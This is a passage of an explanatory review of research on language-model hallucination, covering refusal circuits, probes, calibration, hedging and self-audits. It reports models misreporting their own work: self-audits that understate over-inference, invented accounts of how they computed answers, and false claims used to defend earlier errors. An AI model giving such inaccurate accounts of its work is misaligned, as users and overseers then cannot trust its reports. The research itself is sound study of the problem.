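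"Do I Know This Entity?" asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and left out anything in between. It then calculated how often each feature was active for known and unknown names.

Some features were active almost exclusively for one group, and the best worked across all four categories. One was active for unfamiliar names, including "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Another was active for the real versions of these names. The features appear as the model processes the name in the question, so the information is present before the model starts its answer.

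The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the activations while the model runs. They gave the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to nearly 100 per cent. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered the rate slightly, and altering the model so it could no longer produce the "unknown" pattern lowered it a lot.

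In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. In another, it declined to answer a question about a famous player when they strengthened the "unknown" feature.

This is good evidence that the features influence refusals, but not that they control them in ordinary use. The added patterns were about twice the size of the activations they were added to. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

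The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they changed refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to create a signal of familiarity, which post-training can connect to "I don't know".

### A refusal that is on by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how such a connection works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at the company traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a question. In outline, the process is:

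1. When a user asks a question, features that favour a "can't answer" reply are active by default.
2. If the question contains a name the model recognises, features for known names become active.
3. The known-name features suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the model answers.

The model answered "basketball" when researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replied that it had no record of Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the model's known-answer features during the Batkin question, it answered that he plays chess.

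The same thing can happen without any interference. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and worked against the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without interference, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

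The model made this mistake because its known-name features responded to Karpathy's name and suppressed the refusal, even though recognising his name doesn't mean knowing what he wrote. Once the model was going to answer, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess.

A weakened refusal could also explain why the models in HalluHard guessed more about obscure papers than about invented ones, but HalluHard did not examine activations, so this is a conjecture.

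The circuit is also only a partial explanation. Anthropic cautions that its method captures a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Some interventions had to be very strong to have an effect, and activating the unknown-name features alone did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The evidence comes from a handful of examples from a model that is now old.

### When the activations favour a different answer

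A model's activations contain information about whether a name is familiar before the model answers. They can also contain information about whether the answer it gives is right. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) found in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* that the activations of LLaMA models differed between genuine and fabricated answers. Orgad and colleagues investigated where this information is located and whether it matches what the model writes.

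"LLMs Know More Than They Show" (Orgad et al., 2024) describes probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, trained to distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Information about correctness was strongest at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, reading the activations there instead of at the end of the response raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 to 0.85.

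Next, they had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose the answer most likely to be right. If 20 of the 30 attempts give the same wrong answer and 6 give the right one, a majority vote chooses the wrong answer, but the probe may choose the right one. Using the probe improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was small on trivia questions the model already tended to get right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or alternated between two answers.

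A model can therefore repeatedly output a wrong answer while its activations contain evidence for a better one. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring the truth.

The experiment shows that the activations contain information about whether an answer is right, but not that the model can use it. The probe learned from answers that the researchers had already marked as right or wrong, and the model has no such training when it writes. It would therefore be too strong to say that the model knew the answer and withheld it. The probe also had to choose from the model's own 30 attempts, so it could not help if all of them were wrong.

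Errors that a model makes consistently are harder to detect from its internal state. The researchers trained further probes to recognise particular patterns in the model's repeated answers to a question. The probes were fairly good at identifying questions to which the model gave many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. For questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

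### Recall is not truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that some errors are hard to detect because activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it associates with the subject, not whether the result is true.

Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. The same association can lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is false because he was born in Honolulu. If the same process produces both answers, a detector that reads the process cannot easily tell them apart.

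To test this, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts each. For every wrong answer, they blocked the direct flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the text and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the answer depended on associations with the name, as when a model says Obama was born in Chicago. A small change meant the answer had little to do with the name, as when a model says that someone it has no information about was born in Portland.

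| Llama-3-8B | Errors based on an association | Errors with little association |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of detection methods | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusals after training to refuse such cases | 33% | 82% |

Detection worked well for made-up answers about unfamiliar people but poorly for errors based on an association. Training the model to refuse also worked poorly for errors based on an association, presumably because the model had a weaker internal signal to use.

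This comparison is partly circular. The researchers counted an error as association-based only if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, so the two groups were bound to look alike in that respect. They acknowledge this and point out that the errors also resembled correct answers on measurements they had not used for sorting. The detectors' failure is even more convincing, because it matters in practice however the errors arose.

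Only 16 per cent of Llama's errors are of this kind, but they become more common with famous subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, they made up 14 per cent of all answers, and errors with little association made up 34 per cent. For the least viewed subjects, the figures were 1 and 94 per cent. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a detector that looks for unfamiliarity will miss a larger share of errors than a test on obscure names would suggest.

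A popular misconception should be even harder to detect. If the training text repeats a false claim often enough, the model can recall it in the same way as a true one, and there may be no internal signal of uncertainty.

The signal also varies between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most scores were above chance, but the probabilities of the answer's tokens usually predicted errors about as well, so the probes had learned little that was both new and general. They transferred better between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe that recognises errors in trivia may therefore be detecting something specific to recalling facts, and it shouldn't be trusted on legal reasoning without a separate test.

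### Are there hallucination neurons?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, tried to narrow the signal down to individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up part of a model's activations. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions from six models and trained a classifier that kept only the neurons most useful for telling them apart, fewer than 1 in 1,000. A classifier using these neurons, which the paper calls H-Neurons, identified hallucinated trivia answers with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for one using the same number of random neurons.

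The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about invented things. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. Its H-Neurons scored 43.1 per cent on the invented things, worse than random neurons.

Strengthening the H-Neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of the truth. On this view, the neurons reflect a readiness to answer rather than a belief that the answer is false.

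One of their four tests fits this interpretation less well. In that test, a model counts as over-compliant if it follows a misleading passage in the prompt. Whether following the passage is a fault depends on the task. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for summaries of documents with false claims, a faithful summary had to follow the document.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated part of this work on two small models and confirmed that a few neurons can predict hallucinations. In Gemma 3 4B, between 4 and 9 of the 348,160 neurons predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on a set of web search questions. These scores are probably inflated, because the researchers trained only on questions that the model had answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none.

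The evidence that the neurons cause hallucinations is much weaker. Switching them off lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent on trivia in one model, and from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent on biomedical questions in the other. Cavus and colleagues treat these small but statistically significant drops as support for a causal role, but switching off neurons that cause hallucinations should presumably raise accuracy. Switching off random neurons from the same layers gave accuracies of 48.2 and 50.4 per cent, so in the biomedical test the random neurons changed accuracy more than the chosen ones did.

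The chosen neurons were not unique either. Of the 22 found in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of classifier tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily and discard the rest. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced noticeably different sets, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. The signal is real but seems to be spread over many neurons, so a short list of "hallucination neurons" is one of many possible lists.

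### Not knowing a fact and going beyond the input

These studies mainly concern factual questions, where the model either has the fact or lacks it. Unwarranted extrapolation from a document is a different problem. A model that overstates the result of the headache trial may have learned a great deal about the drug, and its general claim may even be true. A signal of unfamiliarity or falsehood would then not detect the overstatement.

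The closest evidence in this group of studies is an experiment with P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues trained it on questions alone, but it rose when they put a relevant source in the context, and it responded appropriately to good and bad hints for mathematics problems. The estimate therefore depends partly on what the input supplies. But it predicts only whether the model will answer correctly, so a high value doesn't show whether the answer is in the document or the model remembers it from training.

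A better test would separate whether a claim is true from whether a given document supports it. Researchers could give a model a document and four kinds of claim about its subject: true and supported by the document, true but unsupported, false but supported, and false and unsupported. They could then train a probe to identify unsupported claims and check whether it works equally well on true and false ones. A probe that flagged only the false claims would be detecting something about truth or recall. The paired documents of Zahraei and colleagues would be a good starting point because the document changes while the facts stay the same.

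Mirages, in which a model describes an image it wasn't given, would make an even simpler test, since a missing image supports no visual description. These descriptions look to a reader like ones written with an image, but the model's activations may still differ between the two cases. If they do, the model has an internal signal that the image is missing but doesn't act on it. Otherwise, training would have to create that signal before the model could report it.

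## Do models' stated confidence and self-checks reveal their guesses?

A model's activations often contain some information about whether an answer is a guess, but most users see only what the model writes. Its stated confidence and its later checks of its own answers both help reveal guesses to some extent. The best recent models state higher probabilities for right answers than for wrong ones, although models on average overstate their confidence. Hedges in ordinary prose are less informative than stated probabilities. Self-checks are better for sorting one model's answers than for comparing models.

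### Measuring stated confidence

To test stated confidence, researchers ask a model for an answer and the probability that it is right. They then group the answers by stated probability and compare each group with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 200 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 25 |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 10 |
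| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = (100 × 25 + 60 × 10 + 40 × 5) / 200 = 16.5 points, or 0.165

ECE does not measure the direction of the gaps. This model was overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third. Its average stated confidence was 76 per cent and its accuracy was 61.5 per cent, so overall it was overconfident by 14.5 points.

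A low ECE doesn't guarantee that stated confidence is useful. If the model had said "61.5 per cent" after every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used the numbers to find the guesses. ECE also changes with the choice of groups.

The Brier score avoids these problems. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the 90 per cent group, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong answer adds 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.29. If the model had said 65 per cent each time, the average would have been 0.23. A model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. But the score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

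### How well calibrated are recent models?

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88 per cent and their accuracy was 79 per cent.

The models were most overconfident on difficult questions, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists have found the same hard-easy effect in people. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. If a model's accuracy falls from 95 to 50 per cent on harder questions while its stated confidence falls only from 90 to 75, it goes from 5 points underconfident to 25 points overconfident. Its stated confidence is then less reliable on the harder questions, where users most need a warning.

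Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval to control difficulty precisely. The test gives the model a person's sex and minimum age. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables give the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the true probability was 9.6 per cent. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

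LifeEval mainly tests whether a model can work out a probability from information in the question. Recognising a half-remembered fact is a different task, so the reasoning models' good results are only weak evidence that they can identify their own guesses.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Their 200 private multiple-choice questions also cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation and the wording of well-known books. They tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which shared the best Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

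Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing among the four options and always stating 25 per cent. This doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated, because a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. However, a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was clearly miscalibrated.

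On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25 per cent confidence, which is correct for a guess among four options. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these questions. It was most overconfident about spatial reasoning and the wording of books. As in HalluHard, models seem better at recognising a guess when the answer is obviously unknowable than when they have some relevant information. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 50 questions of each type.

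Small models are worse at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better, so the models have information about their accuracy that is missing from the stated number. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced some of this overconfidence to specific components of two models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models represent accuracy and stated confidence almost independently.

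### Hedging in ordinary prose

Few users ask for a percentage. They are more likely to rely on wording, such as the difference between "He was born in 1961" and "I think he was born in 1961". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether such hedges match how consistently a model answers. They measured two quantities for each claim:

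- Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give to claim A after reading only the response. A language model estimated this, and its estimates generally agreed with survey data from people.
- Consistency, conf(A), is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict A.

The score for a response with n claims is

1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Suppose a response says firmly that Barack Obama is an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." If decisiveness and consistency are both 1 for the first claim, but 0.5 and 0.9 respectively for the second, the score is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. The response loses points because it hedges a date that the model gives nearly every time. Yona and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures how well wording matches consistency, not how well an output matches its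 source.

The average score counts every level of consistency equally, and a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 and the Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were often in the wrong places. The models hedged some claims they made consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging.

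In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with no instruction to hedge and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions for each dataset. The exact wording of the instruction made little difference. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to write longer instructions that told other models to reflect on their confidence. These raised scores by up to 61 per cent, and human raters preferred the resulting answers 83 per cent of the time.

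*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical scores for current models at 0.5 to 0.7, and treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedging is unrelated to its consistency. But such a model can score 0.75 if it hedges so that readers give every claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, because the average gap between that figure and its consistency would be 0.25. Some of the improvement from better prompts could therefore come from models hedging every claim more.

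Correlation is a better test because hedging equally on every answer doesn't raise it. Liu and colleagues checked whether models sounded less certain on datasets where their answers were less consistent. For 14 of the 16 models, they found no statistically significant correlation.

Consistency is also an imperfect measure of a model's confidence that an answer is true. A model that repeats the same misconception 20 times counts as fully confident, so it would get a perfect score for stating that misconception firmly. Hedging that scores well on this measure would warn users about inconsistent answers, but not about errors the model makes every time.

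### Hedging in reasoning traces

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that reason at length hedge more appropriately. They scored the decisiveness of each step in the traces of seven models. Training models to reason did not by itself improve the match between wording and internal confidence, and prompts that had helped other models mostly failed.

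Researchers measured internal confidence in three ways and got different results for the same traces. On competition mathematics, the average decisiveness of one DeepSeek model was 0.83. Its average confidence was 0.76 when estimated mainly from activations, 0.91 from token probabilities and 0.73 from resampling. On average, the traces were therefore too decisive according to activations and resampling, but not decisive enough according to token probabilities. The scale for token probabilities also depends on a constant that the researchers chose, so small differences between the measures mean little. Anyone who claims that a model's words misrepresent its confidence should therefore specify how they measured that confidence.

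### Does "I think" have a stable meaning?

A model might use hedges differently from people but still give each one a stable meaning. If "perhaps" always accompanied its most reliable claims, a user who knew this could adjust. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) looks for such meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, it averages the consistency of the sentences containing it.

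These averages predicted fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, but often less well on other datasets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, partly because all its hedges, including "probably" and "possibly", had similar averages.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like these, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. This applies only when the prompt asks for hedges, as theirs did, because many models otherwise rarely hedge.

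### Asking a model to rate its own state

A stated probability could be a good prediction without reporting anything that happened earlier inside the model. A report counts as introspection only if it was caused by the internal state it describes. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether numeric ratings meet this standard. They studied four emotional states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), not confidence in facts, but they used the familiar method of adding a question and reading the number in the reply.

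They trained probes for these states in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and generated 100 conversations with each. After every reply, they made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to rate its state, for example how happy it was, from 0 to 9. They read the probe over the reply before the question and again just before the model gave its rating.

In the cases with a significant positive association, the earlier probe reading explained an average of 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the later one explained 13.6 per cent. The question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. A rating is therefore weak evidence of the model's state before the question.

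However, the ratings did depend to some extent on the models' activations. When the researchers steered the activations along a probe's direction, the matching rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But only 9 of the 32 combinations had a rating that was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three. Larger models did no better on this.

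The later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. The probes may also measure the emotion expressed in the text rather than a separate internal state.

This problem is less serious in practice for stated confidence because, unlike a happiness rating, it can be checked against outside facts. Anyone with an answer key can see whether "90 per cent" answers are usually right. If they are, the number is useful even if the model worked it out only after being asked how confident it was. But the number doesn't show that the model was 90 per cent confident while writing the answer.

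### Three facts and a profile

A percentage or a hedge expresses at most a degree of doubt. A self-audit requires the model to reread its own text and classify each claim as supported or unsupported. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) reports the largest test of this, using a benchmark called MirageBench. The benchmark covers over-inference, so its "mirages" are unsupported user traits, not descriptions of missing images.

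The benchmark has 150 fictional users. The model sees three facts about each, such as:

- "I work as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle."
- "I went rock climbing last weekend and it was amazing!"
- "My cat Pixel knocked over my coffee this morning."

It then does six tasks for each user, such as writing a dating profile. In a separate turn, the same model sees the three facts and its own reply again, lists its claims about the user and sorts them into four categories. A grounded claim restates a fact, and a reasonable claim follows from a fact by a single common-sense step. A stereotyped claim relies on the user's group or occupation, for example that a software engineer's apartment is modern and functional. A fabricated claim has no basis in the facts. Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference.

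An independent judge, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted the claims in every reply and sorted them into the same categories, labelling 143,616 claims from 12 models. Over-inferences made up between 35 and 49 per cent of each model's claims, averaging 41.6 per cent. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. Only about a quarter of the claims restated what the user had said.

The rate depended heavily on the task:

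| Task | Stereotyped (%) | Fabricated (%) | Over-inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Letter of recommendation | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Main source of stress | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
| Weekend itinerary | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Dating profile | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Birthday gift | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

A model can suggest a gift for a climber from what the user said. But a letter of recommendation has to describe achievements, and the three facts provided rarely include any, so the models invented mentoring and leadership. The same pattern appears with missing images and unfinished coding tasks.

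### Sorting replies and comparing models

The self-audits often differed from the judge on how much over-inference there was. The last column below shows how well each model's self-audit picked out which of its own replies had an above-median rate of over-inference, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Model | Self-reported over-inference (%) | Judged over-inference (%) | AUROC |
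|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 48.7 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1 | 45.1 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 33.0 | 44.6 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 40.8 | 45.4 | 0.78 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0.76 |
| Claude-Opus-4-6 | 41.6 | 35.4 | 0.80 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 43.2 | 35.1 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 45.4 | 44.5 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4 | 38.5 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 49.0 | 37.6 | 0.61 |
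| GLM-5.1 | 49.6 | 40.2 | 0.77 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2 | 43.1 | 0.81 |

Across all 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have higher judged rates of it (rank correlation −0.60). Qwen3-8B, for example, had the lowest self-reported rate and the highest judged rate. Within most models, however, replies with high self-reported rates also tended to have high judged rates.

These results are compatible because a model's overall strictness doesn't affect how it ranks its own replies. Suppose a strict model writes two replies with judged rates of 20 and 40 per cent, and its self-audits give 40 and 60 per cent. A lenient model writes two replies with judged rates of 40 and 60 per cent, and its self-audits give 5 and 10 per cent. Each model ranks its own replies correctly, but anyone who compared the models by their self-audits would choose the lenient one, which over-infers more.

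The negative correlation is the weaker of the two findings. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. It also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the published rates give a correlation of only about −0.33. Sun and colleagues describe the result as exploratory. The safer conclusion is that a low self-reported rate is no evidence that a model over-infers less than others.

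The ranking within models is also limited to whole replies rather than individual claims, because the model and the judge listed claims separately and the researchers could not match the two lists. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims per reply and the judge about 12. An AUROC of 0.80 therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5.5 correctly labels a particular sentence as fabricated.

### What counts as over-inference?

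All the judged rates rely on one language model as the judge. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 95 per cent when deciding only whether a claim was an over-inference. That is reassuring, but there was only one annotator and no second judge. The judge also comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate. A judge from another developer would help to rule out bias, though the shared company isn't evidence of it.

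A more basic objection is that some tasks require invention. One prompt is "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", and another, for a letter, includes the instruction "Make it convincing." The models also had a general instruction to be "specific and personalized". A user who asks for a description of their home presumably knows that the answer is a guess. The judge still counted such guesses as over-inference, and the four categories don't record whether the model hedged. The 57.8 per cent rate for homes is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would mislead someone.

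The letter is a more serious case because an employer will eventually read it without knowing that the model had only three facts. An invented achievement is then a false statement to someone who never asked for fiction. The gift task is also hard to excuse in this way, since it can be done well from the facts alone, yet more than a quarter of the claims were over-inferences.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of those claims incorrect. A model listing inferences can choose the safe ones, so this isn't a fair comparison with the writing tasks. The result does suggest asking for a list of supported claims before asking for the letter.

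Unsupported claims can also last beyond one reply if the model stores them. In a small pilot, models updated profiles of two users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred traits to 125. The prompt encouraged this growth by telling the models to keep each entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. But one profile kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun", which came close to a direct contradiction.

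### Defending an early mistake

Errors can carry over from one turn to the next, as in HalluHard, but one error can also produce new ones within a single answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly said no, and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

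In one study, researchers wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "yes" or "no" more than 95 per cent of the time, before working through the problem. When the answer was wrong, the models then justified it with a false claim. In a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. All the claims in this check were false, so a tendency to answer "no" could explain some of this success.

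Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced the errors. Current reasoning models do this by default, so they are less likely to commit to an answer in the first word. But a false step in the reasoning can also commit them to a wrong answer. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its response almost always included a claim that it could recognise as false when shown that claim separately.

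Newer work suggests models have particular trouble correcting text they have written themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in text from outside. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in the outside text. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that were not trained to reason. Starting the next sentence with "But" or "However" prompted some corrections, so the models could find at least some of the errors.

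A fresh session may therefore work better than asking "Are you sure?" in the same one. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this and cites earlier findings that correction within a session can turn right answers into wrong ones. But a fresh session helps only if the model has the information needed to spot the mistake. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors may be harder for them to correct. If this hypothesis is right, self-correction doesn't necessarily improve as models do.

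### What self-reports are good for

Stated confidence and self-audits are most useful for deciding what to check first. An editor with time to verify 20 of a model's 100 claims can start with those the model rates least certain. This works even if every percentage is too high, as long as the ratings put the claims in roughly the right order.

Deciding which claims to accept without checking is harder, because the percentages themselves have to be right. A developer can correct them using a sample of checked answers, which in the invented example above would mean reading "90 per cent" as 65 per cent. Because of the hard-easy effect, the questions in the sample must be about as difficult as those users will ask. A correction based on school science questions, for example, would leave a model badly overconfident on obscure case law.

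Neither method works when a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence, as many small models do. Hedged claims are worth checking, but a confident tone doesn't make checking unnecessary. Comparing two models requires checking their claims against the same standard.

Self-audits also have an advantage in MirageBench because the model has the three facts and its own reply in front of it, so it can judge each claim by reading, as anyone else could. A model that answers a question from memory has no such list of facts to check its answer against.

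## Why can a model often not say where a claim came from?

Suppose a model's summary of the headache trial states that participants took 50 mg twice a day, and a user asks where that dose came from. The model has no log of its earlier work to consult. It generates its answer one token at a time, just as it generated the summary, so the answer can be a hallucination too. The model may answer "It was in the methods section" even if the source has no methods section, because that is a likely continuation.

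The model's activations usually still contain some record of the earlier computation. In experiments, models can sometimes use such a record, but not reliably. Hardly any of these experiments test the question this user asked.

### What a later answer can draw on

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The software stores what attention will need again in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing it. When the user asks about the dose, the model can therefore draw on both the visible words and their stored activations.

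Deleting the cache does little harm as long as the text remains. A token's activations depend only on the model and the text up to that token, so the software can recompute them almost exactly.

Even so, the record is incomplete. Attention at each layer can read only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, so the model can make little use of information that first appears near the top of the stack. The software picked "50" from probabilities that are computed after the last layer and never enter the cache. The text doesn't show those probabilities either, because the dose looks the same whether "50" narrowly beat "100" or was almost certain.

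The text that shows where a claim came from may also be missing. Some products delete a model's reasoning trace before the user's next message, and long conversations may lose old documents or search results. If a deleted trace contained the words "no dose given, but 50 mg is typical", the best evidence of where the dose came from is gone. Recomputing the activations won't recover it, because the software now computes them from text without the trace.

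A model has even less record of the source when it recalls a claim from training. Pretraining adjusts the parameters slightly for each passage, but it doesn't attach the passage's title to what the model learned. A model asked which paper reported a fact has to recall the paper as a separate fact, or guess.

Ordinary training also does little to make a model use the record it has. In the pretraining text, people answer questions such as "How did you work that out?" with accounts of their own thinking, and a model can predict those accounts well by imitating them. In post-training, raters see an explanation but not the activations, so they can reward it only for seeming right. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the training data is full of demonstrations of introspection, which a model can copy whether or not it can introspect.

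### Explanations borrowed from people

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One process estimates the sum while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which 6 plus 9 makes 15 and the one carries over to the tens. The researchers did not see that method in the activations.

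Other models may add in even less familiar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as helices, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. People don't describe their own arithmetic this way, so a model that imitates people won't either.

Sometimes a model's account of its own process is obviously borrowed from human accounts. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model replied that it had jotted down words and phrases, pictured elephants on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times", though it had no means of reading anything aloud.

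If asked where the 50 mg dose came from, a model could easily imitate the explanation a person would give. People who state a dose in a summary usually found it in the paper, so the imitated explanation will usually mention the paper.

### What reasoning traces leave out

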